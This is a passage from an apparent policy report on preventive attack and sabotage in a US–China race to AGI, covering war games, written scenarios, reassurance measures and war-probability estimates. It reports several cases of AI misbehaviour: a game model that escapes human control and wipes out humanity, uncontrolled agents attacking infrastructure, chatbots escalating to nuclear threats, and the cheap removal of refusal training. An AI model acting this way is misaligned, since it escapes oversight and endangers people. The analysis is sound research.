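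The auction example shows what such a government would have to believe. If Chinese leaders thought an American AGI would be 30% as bad for them as a nuclear war, they would accept up to a 30% risk of nuclear war if attacking were certain to prevent the AGI. If an attack had only a one-in-four chance of preventing it, they would accept no more than a 7.5% risk. If they believed Fearon's argument, they would accept less risk in both cases, because they would expect their nuclear weapons to still protect what they cared about most.

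The Cuban missile crisis is better evidence that leaders will run nuclear risks than that they will launch a preventive attack. Kennedy chose a blockade over air strikes. He had photographs of the missiles and a clear demand, that the Soviet Union remove them. A government that wanted to stop a rival's intelligence explosion would find it much harder to specify what the rival had to do, or to verify that it had done it.

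Rendall and colleagues also question whether people can predict what a superintelligence could do to nuclear deterrence, comparing the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that we can't compare policies sensibly if we allow AGI any power that physics permits. The comparison is a good reason not to feel certain that deterrence will survive, but it gives a government no deadline for attacking and no reason to think an attack would succeed.

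Fearon's argument is much less reassuring about sabotage than about war. Mueller expects attacks below some threshold to carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, although nobody knows exactly where that threshold is. A government that trusted its deterrent completely might still corrupt a rival's training run to protect its economy or its influence abroad.

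## War games and exercises about crises near AGI

No government has yet faced a rival close to AGI, so researchers have asked people to act out such a crisis. In a typical exercise, small groups play governments or companies for a few hours, while a facilitator describes events and decides what each move achieves. Participants have to work out what is happening, and they often disagree, whereas in Root's mathematical games the payoffs determine the best move.

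### A race in which the loser can attack

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as AI companies, think tanks, universities and insurers. In at least 39 games, some players worked on AI or AI policy or were training to do so.

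Players usually form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions, such as a treaty or a blockade, and decides how to spend its research effort. It can keep either decision secret. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done. The facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI.

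The facilitators give a rough idea of how often some things happened.

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or research secrets | Among the most common events |
| Attack by the side that was behind | "Quite a few" games |
| Chinese seizure of TSMC's plants, mainly for compute | About a third of the most recent games |
| Agreement to slow down or to build the AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one side cheating |
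| Use of nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delays releasing its finished AI for safety reasons | Never, though facilitators nearly always offered the choice |

Attacks by the runner-up usually came near the end. In one example, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is close to the final breakthrough and launch a joint cyber operation to stop or steal the work. Other runners-up used military force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the losing side feels justified in attacking because, without a treaty to protect it, it sees the winner's AI as a threat to its existence.

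Burdette and Demelash expect the opposite pattern, in which a country that already has AGI attacks to preserve its monopoly. The difference may arise because the game has a final turn, which real governments never face. Teams often build the most advanced AI on that turn, so the winner has no time to use it against a rival that is catching up. A team about to lose on the final turn also has no reason to fear later punishment.

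The seizures of TSMC's plants slowed but did not stop American AI. In some games, China got the captured plants running again and gained compute. This seems generous to China, given how much foreign equipment, materials and software the plants need.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armies, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. This fits Debs and Monteiro's theory of hidden arming.

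Players often put off serious negotiations until the last turns, and these late talks usually failed. Even when the two governments reached a hurried agreement, one side often broke it, and the game ended in cyber or military conflict. The best outcomes came from building trust over years and then signing a treaty with strict verification.

The facilitators came to believe that such a treaty should also guarantee the survival of both political systems. They recognise the commitment problem here, since China might promise to let Western countries build their own advanced AI and then break that promise once it was ahead. They suggest building technical safeguards for the agreement into the AI itself and letting outsiders check that they are there, which would require closer cooperation on such sensitive technology than any two rivals have ever achieved.

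TIME watched a session in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American ban on chip exports, the teams kept racing, and human-level AI came within reach by 2027. No player spent anything on safety research that turn. One team then released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity, which ended the game with no winner.

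Senior American officials have also held exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room to prepare for AGI. Officials played the roles of the United States and China to see how a race might unfold. These players were closer to real decisions than those in other exercises, but outsiders know the least about their sessions because the details are classified.

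### Advising an American president

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. In most accounts, they play senior officials who meet to advise the president, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. Players discuss one set of events and then receive an update in which the crisis usually gets worse. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

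*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a possible Chinese breakthrough. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks the government for support because its AI has passed a test that the company considers proof of AGI.

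Players first questioned whether China could meet its deadline and whether the American company really had AGI. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many wanted to invest in the companies and relax energy regulations, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed about how the United States would suffer if China got AGI first. Those who expected the first country to get AGI to gain a large and lasting advantage were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who cared most about staying ahead wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who cared most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

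The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Doing so could leave no time for a study like Robert Johnson's on the Chinese bomb.

Players in 2025 treated the scenario's $200 billion Chinese programme as a crisis. That figure would alarm American officials less today, because Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, though a programme of that size would still be a major change for China.

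A second RAND scenario shows how easily a government could blame the wrong country. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began with a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker on American robots, vehicles, power systems and water supplies. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

If China had done it, players considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to deter or forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down computer networks. They could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time.

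In the second turn, a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had spent that week mobilising against China would now need China's help. Players had also favoured more aggressive responses because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. They identified a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

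RAND's *Breakwater*, a game from April 2026, models the decision whether to attack a rival's AI programme more directly than either of the previous scenarios, neither of which is mainly about that decision. Its players are uncertain about the threat.

### A malfunction near Taiwan

Stanford University's Hoover Institution runs a game in which Americans play Chinese military leaders. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a session that Keating joined in Washington in autumn 2025. The participants, a bipartisan group of political staff and China specialists, played vice-chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Their job was to advise Xi Jinping.

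In the game, the United States announces in May 2026 that it will send Taiwan missiles that would make an invasion much harder. China responds with large military exercises, and an American aircraft carrier arrives for exercises with Australian and Japanese forces. A Chinese maritime militia then fires on an American helicopter but kills no one.

In one war game, a Chinese commander asked to switch on a new AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area. The system was 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group agreed to use it, but only if a human gave the final order to fire. A few days later, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing several people on board. American politicians demanded revenge, and Chinese intelligence reported that Trump was close to announcing a formal alliance with Taiwan.

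According to Keating, every group in the game kept a human in control of the AI, however dangerous the crisis became. This is some evidence that people are reluctant to hand such decisions to machines. The malfunction was part of the game's script, so it is not evidence that AI will cause a war.

The crisis also had nothing to do with AGI. Hoover's earlier *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, likewise gave players a new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan. These games are more useful for studying how a crisis could escalate than why a government might start a preventive war. But the two problems could overlap if, for example, a Chinese leadership that already feared an American breakthrough took an incident at sea as a reason to act before its position got worse.

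### Written scenarios

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed story about an intelligence explosion. Early in 2027 China steals the weights of the leading American model. The American president responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but they do little damage because China has moved much of its compute to a well-protected site. Both countries then move forces towards Taiwan.

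In the story, as AI takes over AI research, American officials consider strikes on Chinese data centres, and Chinese leaders consider acting against Taiwan to cut off American chips. There are two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the United States slows down and keeps control of its AI. Neither ending includes a major war between the United States and China, and in both, AI systems help the two countries reach a deal.

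The forecasters drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in writing *AI 2027*. They have also run exercises based on the story, in which players take roles such as the American president, the Chinese government, an AI company's chief executive and the AI itself. The story and the exercises therefore support each other less than independent sources would. If players who start in the world of *AI 2027* turn to sabotage, it may be partly because the story put them in a situation that favors it.

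In March 2025 about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for an exercise in which they discussed, without role-play, what AI might look like in 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise the discussion in *AI National Security Scenarios*. In one scenario, two or more actors each control a superintelligence, and competition between them could lead to a "hyperwar".

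Their recommendations for avoiding it include arms control and limits on AI in important military decisions. They also suggest that governments consider agreeing on predictable steps for sabotage and retaliation, so that neither side escalates suddenly or by mistake. This resembles Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of MAIM and has the same weakness, because the rules would help only if both governments could tell who had attacked them and how badly.

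### How the exercises compare

The table compares the main exercises and the *AI 2027* story.

| Exercise | Who made China's decisions | What caused the crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly Western players | A rival close to transformative AI | Widespread espionage, with attacks by the runner-up in quite a few games |
| Two Moonshots | Nobody | A Chinese AGI programme, then an American claim to have AGI | Disagreement over whether to outpace China or seek an understanding |
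| Robot Insurgency | Nobody | A cyberattack by an unknown attacker | Players wanted to know who was responsible before choosing a response |
| Hoover game | American staff and China specialists | A standoff over Taiwan, then an AI malfunction | Players kept humans in control of the AI |
| *AI 2027* | The writers | Theft of a model, then an intelligence explosion | Sabotage and threats of force, followed by a deal |

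Players and writers turned to espionage and sabotage much more readily than to open force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players seemed to think cyberattacks broke fewer norms. This fits the history of Iran's nuclear programme, where years of sabotage came before the bombing.

In these games, fear of what the winner would do caused more conflict than the technology itself. In Intelligence Rising, attacks became more likely when one side was about to finish and the other had no assurance that it would survive as an independent power. In Two Moonshots, belief in a first-mover advantage made players more aggressive even though neither country had used AGI against the other. Both results agree with Burdette and Demelash's account of preventive attack.

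In the exercises, short deadlines made talks harder and drastic action more attractive. But the exercises do not separate the effect of a short deadline from that of a large expected advantage. Players who think AGI will arrive within months often also think it will bring a large advantage, so either belief could explain an aggressive choice. The timing model treats the deadline and the advantage as separate quantities, and a government could expect one without the other.

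### What such games can prove

A game's rules can determine much of its result. In the Paris session, the American chip ban increased the chance of an invasion because the moderator ruled that it did. TIME notes that Intelligence Rising also assumes that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. If those assumptions are wrong, the resulting stories are of little use for understanding the real world.

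The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly so that players would take rapid progress seriously. They were surprised when real progress was closer to the game than to their forecasts. This makes the game's technology more believable, but not its attacks, which depended on the players and facilitators.

The same three people helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the 43 games and contributed to the paper about them. They filled in a standard record for only 17 games and relied more on memory for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems. A phrase such as "quite a few games" is therefore an experienced facilitator's impression and is too imprecise to convert into a percentage.

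Chinese leaders are largely missing from these exercises. Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, while eight were entirely online. Many players were more comfortable in Western roles. Players tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if a treaty protected Western countries' independence. But these games show how mostly Western players imagine China, and Xi and his advisers may behave very differently.

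RAND's exercises avoid this problem by leaving out China's decisions, but players can then recommend an aggressive policy without anyone on the other side misreading it or retaliating. The Robot Insurgency runs also had few senior officials. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run consisted almost entirely of analysts, most of them junior.

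The losses in a war game aren't real, so players may take risks out of curiosity, or because an attack makes a better story than another round of talks. They may also act more cautiously than they would in a real crisis, when they would be tired, frightened and under pressure from their own supporters. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

Running more games would reduce only the error due to chance. If a third of 43 games ended in an attack, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 14 percentage points. With a thousand games, it would be about three. But every game would still use the same rules, and the result would still describe the game's players rather than governments.

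AI could play thousands of games cheaply, but it might not play like a person. Keating cites a February 2026 study from King's College London in which chatbots playing war games were very willing to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs Hoover's war games, has seen similar behaviour. Other researchers found that different instructions made the models less aggressive. If the wording of the instructions can change the results that much, the results of many AI games would mostly reflect that wording.

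People who run these exercises generally do not claim to calculate odds. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as preparedness, not prediction. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong. According to War on the Rocks, a magazine about defence and foreign policy, a game's value, particularly if it is played only once or twice, lies in how people reach their decisions as well as what they decide. Players bring professional habits and unspoken beliefs that might never come up in an interview.

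Smith and colleagues argue that because the effects of AGI are so uncertain, American policy will probably develop in response to crises, but officials can at least use exercises to find out beforehand what they would need. Players in their exercise discovered that they had no quick way to identify an AI attacker, no good list of the systems most at risk and no detailed plan for shutting those systems down. A government could fix these problems without knowing how likely such an attack is.

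Games could also show more about the causes of preventive attack if researchers changed one fact at a time. They could tell some randomly chosen groups that a rival will have AGI in six months, and tell the others that it will take three years. If the first groups were much more likely to choose sabotage or strikes, that would be evidence that short deadlines make people more aggressive, even if the percentages themselves meant little. Abbink and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their laboratory study of preventive war. RAND plans to look for trends once it has enough runs of a single scenario.

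## What raises or lowers the risk of attack during a crisis

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American company is weeks away from AGI, or American intelligence reports the same about a Chinese company. Whether the government receiving the report attacks will depend on how good its information is, how easy an attack looks, whether it could hide its role, whether it can talk to its rival, and what it expects the winner of the race to AGI to do. Governments can influence most of these factors before a crisis, but a measure that lowers the risk in one way often raises it in another.

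### Secrecy and visibility

Being able to see a rival's progress lowers the risk of attack if the rival is further from AGI than it seems, but raises the risk if the rival has made a real breakthrough.

In the papers by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading countries and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree to make military AI look different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware or adding watermarks that outsiders could check. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets.

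Making military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI could calm fears about particular weapons. Long-range rockets are a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos but still launched space rockets from above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. A similar separation in AI would do less to calm fears about AGI itself, because a breakthrough could come in an ordinary commercial data centre.

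### Bad intelligence and the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) reports that a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn its answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the claim look like normal intelligence.

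Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation and discovered the chatbot's mistake, according to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

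The incident is not direct evidence about fear of AGI, because officials were worried about nuclear parts in the middle of a war. China also might not have responded to a boarding with force. The AI had not gone rogue, and Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the chatbot misled the military while a person was directly supervising it.

But a false report about a Chinese AGI could spread in the same way. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for checking the output. Officials caught this mistake by going back to the original evidence, but a government might not think it had time to do that if AGI seemed weeks away. Boarding the ship would also have revealed the mistake, whereas bombing a data centre would destroy much of the evidence of what it had been used for.

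Even good intelligence can mislead when the event it warns of is rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is about to reach AGI, and that analysts would raise the alarm 90% of the time if this were true and 10% of the time if it were not. If they raise the alarm, the chance that the rival is about to reach AGI is only 32%. A second alarm from an equally good, independent source would raise the chance to 81%. But the second alarm would add much less if both sets of analysts relied on the same chatbot or intercepts.

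### Vulnerable facilities and hidden attacks

Easy targets and a good chance of staying anonymous make an attack more tempting. Mueller points out that even a poor chance of success won't deter an attacker who has almost nothing to lose by trying, as may be the case with a cyberattack.

Better security and better tracing of attacks can together deter an attack that neither would deter alone. Suppose that disabling a rival's project is worth 100 to the attacker, that an attempt costs 1, and that it has a 20% chance of working. The attacker's expected gain is 19. If the rival improves its security and cuts the chance of success to 5%, the expected gain falls to 4. If the rival instead improves its tracing, so that it has a 10% chance of identifying the attacker and imposing a punishment worth 50, the expected gain is 14. If the rival does both, the attacker can expect to lose 1.

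### What each side expects the winner to do

A government has less reason to attack if it expects to live tolerably well with a rival that has AGI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not "trample" them by using a decisive advantage to threaten their survival.

They argue that rivals don't need to be certain they are safe. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that it would then trample China. The overall chance of disaster is then 10%. If American reassurance cut the last figure from 40% to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make war look riskier. If China also expected to catch up eventually, American restraint would need to last only until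 then.

Private companies build American AI, but that may not reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw an extension of American power in the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system played the board game Go better than any human. Mueller advises a government that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the companies have more influence over such talk than Washington does, and that they have good reason to impress investors.

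### Talks between Washington and Beijing

According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), Trump announced joint guardrails in November, the White House has taken steps towards an AI hotline with China, and American and Chinese security experts have proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI.

A hotline would be most useful when there is an innocent explanation. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, for example, a call to Beijing might have helped players work out whether China was behind the attack, though they would still have had to decide whether to believe the answer. A hotline would be less useful if one country was about to get AGI, because that country could privately promise not to abuse it whether or not it meant to keep the promise.

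Patell and Guest still see value in regular talks. Each round gives China fresh evidence of what American leaders want, which matters because leaders and their aims can change. Talks also help Washington find out whether China believes American promises and whether it is considering an attack. Mueller warns against assuming that the two countries will stay as hostile as they are now. In 2025 he expected both to have new leaders before AGI arrived, but if it arrives in 2027, Trump and Xi may well still be in power.

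### Mueller's three approaches

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme under three headings.

**Protect and preempt** means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country can shoot down missiles, hide its best facilities, strengthen buildings and software, and keep spare capacity. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and tighter security slows research. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. The country could also strike the rival's means of attack first, but this could start the war it was trying to avoid.

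**Threaten and respond** means deterring an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh the attacker's gain. This may be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. Making the threat believable is difficult. A threat to hit the attacker's AI programme in return may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might willingly lose its weaker programme to destroy the leader's. The victim would then have to threaten something the attacker values more, which raises the risk of escalation. Announcing exactly what would trigger retaliation makes a threat clearer, but also lets the rival see how far it can go without provoking a response.

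**Reassure and reward** means making peace more attractive. Mueller's example of what can happen when peace looks unattractive is Japan in 1941, whose leaders were desperate enough to start a disastrous war. The United States could let American and Chinese companies develop some AI together, share technology or be more open about its plans. It could even deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable, although this would be hard when many private companies own them. But sharing technology could make China more capable of attacking, and a reputation for hostility changes slowly. Either side could also break its promises later, which is the commitment problem again. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well.

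### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest give two reasons why China might doubt an American promise of restraint. AGI could make the United States so powerful that it could break the promise with little consequence to itself. American leaders could also be replaced, or become more ambitious once they had that power.

They compare several ways to make such a promise more believable.

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
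|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that would embarrass a president who broke it | Voters may not care, and other countries may be too weak to punish the United States |
| Sunk costs | Spending money now to show good intentions | An aggressive government would spend it too |
| Instalment costs | Paying every year for research on making AI follow its rules | An aggressive government would pay this too |
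| Reducible costs | Giving up assets that the United States recovers only if it keeps its promise | The assets may be worth too little to matter |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Building AI that cannot or will not help to trample another country | Nobody knows how to do this reliably or prove it to a rival |

Spending money on goodwill can't show China that an American government is peaceful, because an aggressive one would be willing to spend as much. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a peaceful government. An aggressive one would value the same peace at 60, since it would also gain the chance to dominate China, so it would pay any price the peaceful one would.

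An escrow, in which a third party holds assets until both sides have met their obligations, would give the United States something to lose if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest housing many American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The deposit would have to be enormous, since AGI might make the United States much richer. If the American economy grew tenfold, a deposit worth 10% of today's economy would be worth only 1% of the new one. The United States might also take the chips back by force, but only if it did so before the host could destroy them.

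Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would reassure China only if it believed that the known models followed these rules and that the United States had no secret models. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Even if today's models refused to help violate another country's sovereignty, they might help build later models that didn't refuse.

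Congress could also demand a bigger say before the United States attacks another country, but the wording of the law would affect whether it covered an AI-assisted first strike. One earlier bill covered combat expected to last more than a week, and such a strike might be over sooner.

More speculatively, the United States could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or a system that automatically destroys or locks important American assets if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest say the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today. They doubt that any of the measures they propose would fully reassure China if it were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage and wanted to abuse that advantage. If China were less sure, they think several measures together might be enough.

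### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM's threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society better able to survive attacks and accidents. Mazarr wants a country to be able to retaliate whatever happens, so that no rival could expect to get away with an attack made possible by superintelligence.

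The strategy fits Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead, its rival might no longer trust the promise or its own ability to retaliate. Investing to keep up could also make the promise less convincing, because China would see the American government talking about restraint while racing as hard as before.

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy is inspired by developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Its two main parts are making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI-enabled military capabilities. The priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

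A government that expects to survive a rival's AGI has less reason to attack to stop the rival from building it. AGI Rideout could therefore make the United States both less likely to attack and a less tempting target, without needing China's agreement. The harder part is developing countermeasures to weapons that don't exist yet. The United States might not have time to build them if progress were very fast, and China might see some of them as preparations for an attack.

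### Where the measures conflict

Openness can reassure a rival but also help it choose targets. An inspector who visits a data centre to check what it is training also learns about its layout, power supply and security. Published test results reveal much less, and satellites can already find the largest sites. Marking military AI would also show an attacker which systems matter most.

Hardening can also raise the risk of attack. If China moved its best AI research underground, it could say that it was only protecting itself, but American officials might conclude that it was preparing to rush to build AGI and wanted to be safe from sabotage while it did. They would also know that an attack would be much harder once the move was complete. If the move would take six months, they would have six months to act. Hardening is therefore safest when it happens early and gradually, before either country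 seems close to AGI.

Mueller considers most protective measures fairly unthreatening because they add little offensive power. That reasoning works better for armies than for AI, because a rival that fears AGI worries about the research itself, and a well-protected laboratory can finish its research with less risk from attack. Keeping backups and spare chips may look less alarming than building bunkers, but it has the same effect.

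Several attempts to show restraint could also backfire. Chips held abroad might be easier to attack, as Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were. Patell and Guest suggest stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but warn that this could signal that such weapons are coming. The promise Mazarr proposes, not to attack AI programmes, would be hard to believe if the Pentagon were planning the strikes that Stokes wants it to study. The promise would also rule out the Protective Actions in MIRI's draft treaty unless it made an exception for them.

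Mueller thinks it is clearly desirable to get better at finding out who carried out a covert attack. This would make sabotage riskier for the attacker without threatening a country that has done nothing. It would also make the victim less likely to blame a rival for an accident or somebody else's attack.

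## Estimates of the probability of great-power war

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller counted about two wars per century among the leading powers over the past 500 years. *An End to War?*, a summary of his research from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, gives this as a 2% chance of war in any one year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war is about 18% over ten years and 80% over 80 years.

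No war on that scale has broken out since 1945. If the risk had stayed at 2% a year, the chance of going those 81 years without one would have been about 19%. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until 1953, and if that war counts, the period shrinks to 73 years and the chance rises to 23%. Braumoeller thinks it would take about 150 years without such a war to establish a trend. At 2% a year, the chance of going that long without one is about 5%.

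### Trend or luck

The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known defender of the view that war has declined. The World Economic Forum's *Are levels of global violence falling?* (2016) reports his suggestion that wars between states could one day disappear, as chattel slavery mostly has. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, lists four common explanations for the long peace: nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, growing trade and international institutions. The spread of democracy can't explain peace between the United States and China, because China isn't a democracy.

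In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether the relative peace since the Second World War could be due to chance. He used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Large wars began every 2.7 years on average between 1914 and 1939, but every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003.

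Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. He kept the years in which wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical record, so that the underlying risk never changed. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. Most wars are fairly small and a few are gigantic, so long quiet periods are normal even when the risk is constant. Clauset estimates that the postwar pattern would have to last roughly another century to be good evidence that the risk has changed. If it hasn't, the chance of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War is 43% per century.

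Braumoeller reaches a similar conclusion in Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). Assuming 50 wars over the next 100 years, he puts the chance that at least one kills more than 1% of humanity in battle at about 13%. He does find an improvement in how often states start conflicts. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), that rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

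A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) argues that Braumoeller attacks a straw man, because he mainly refutes a steady decline over centuries, whereas Pinker describes a jagged and reversible decline that happened mostly after 1945. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found real shifts in the statistics at around 1910 and 1950. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) found some evidence of a decline from 1947, but none when using the raw sizes of wars.

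Clauset's failure to detect a change is also weak evidence that nothing changed, since his data include only five large wars after 1940. His test covers every war between states, most of which involved no nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence could have made an American war with China much less likely without visibly changing the totals. However, the historian Azar Gat, cited in the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, points out that the 19th century had two long periods of peace among the great powers, the second of which ended in 1914.

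A forecaster can combine both views by giving each some chance of being right. Suppose the annual risk since 1945 has been either 2% or 0.5%, and that both looked equally likely at the start. Eighty-one years of peace are about 3.4 times as likely under the lower risk, so the probability that the lower figure is correct rises from 50% to 77%. The chance of a great-power war in the next ten years is then about 8%. 80,000 Hours similarly adjusts the historical rate and estimates a 45% chance by 2100, or about 20% by 2050 if the annual risk stays constant.

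### What forecasters expect

On the website Metaculus, volunteers estimate the probability of future events, and the site combines their estimates. MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021), two accounts on the site, posted the question *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* The table shows the combined estimate for this question in mid-November 2025, estimates for related questions from the same day, and two older forecasts quoted by 80,000 Hours.

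| Question | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 | November 2025 (575 forecasters) | 15% |
| Active warfare between the US and China before 2027 | November 2025 (294 forecasters) | 2.5% |
| US–China war before 2050 | November 2025 (60 forecasters) | 15% |
| Nuclear conflict between any of the US, China and Taiwan before 2035 | November 2025 (28 forecasters) | 1.5% |
| At least 100 deaths in conflict between China and Taiwan by 2050 | June 2023 | 68% |
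| World war before 2050 with more than 10 million deaths | March 2023 (1,640 predictions) | 20% |

A 15% chance by 2035 is about 1.8% a year. That is close to Braumoeller's historical rate for war between any of the great powers, though this question covers only one pair.

The numbers are rough. The forecasts for war before 2035 and before 2050 are identical, probably because different people answered the two questions. Taken literally, they would mean there is no risk of war in the 15 years between those dates. The nuclear forecast comes from only 28 people, but it suggests that they expect most wars over Taiwan to stay conventional.

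The Metaculus forecast for 2035 has also fluctuated, from 17% in June 2023 to 10% in January 2025 and 15% that November. AI improved throughout, even as the forecast fell, so these changes are weak evidence of how much forecasters worry about AI.

Possible wars between other pairs of countries add to the total risk. In autumn 2025, the Metaculus page for a question by havlickova.blanka (2021) showed a 2% chance of war between China and Russia by 2035, 12% for China and India, and 12% for the United States and China. If the three risks were independent, the chance of at least one of these wars would be about 24%, compared with 17% at a constant risk of 2% a year. Some of the difference may come from what counts as a war, since a limited border war between China and India would hardly belong on Braumoeller's list.

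The most recent official view on Taiwan is more reassuring about the near future. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 1 October that American officials considered an invasion before 2028 unlikely. They cited delays in China's military preparations, anti-corruption campaigns in its armed forces, and Beijing's hope that Taiwan's 2028 election would go its way. They thought China might consider force after the election if the Democratic Progressive Party won again. None of these reasons involves AI, so an American AI breakthrough in 2027 could make the forecast wrong.

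### Surveys and tournaments

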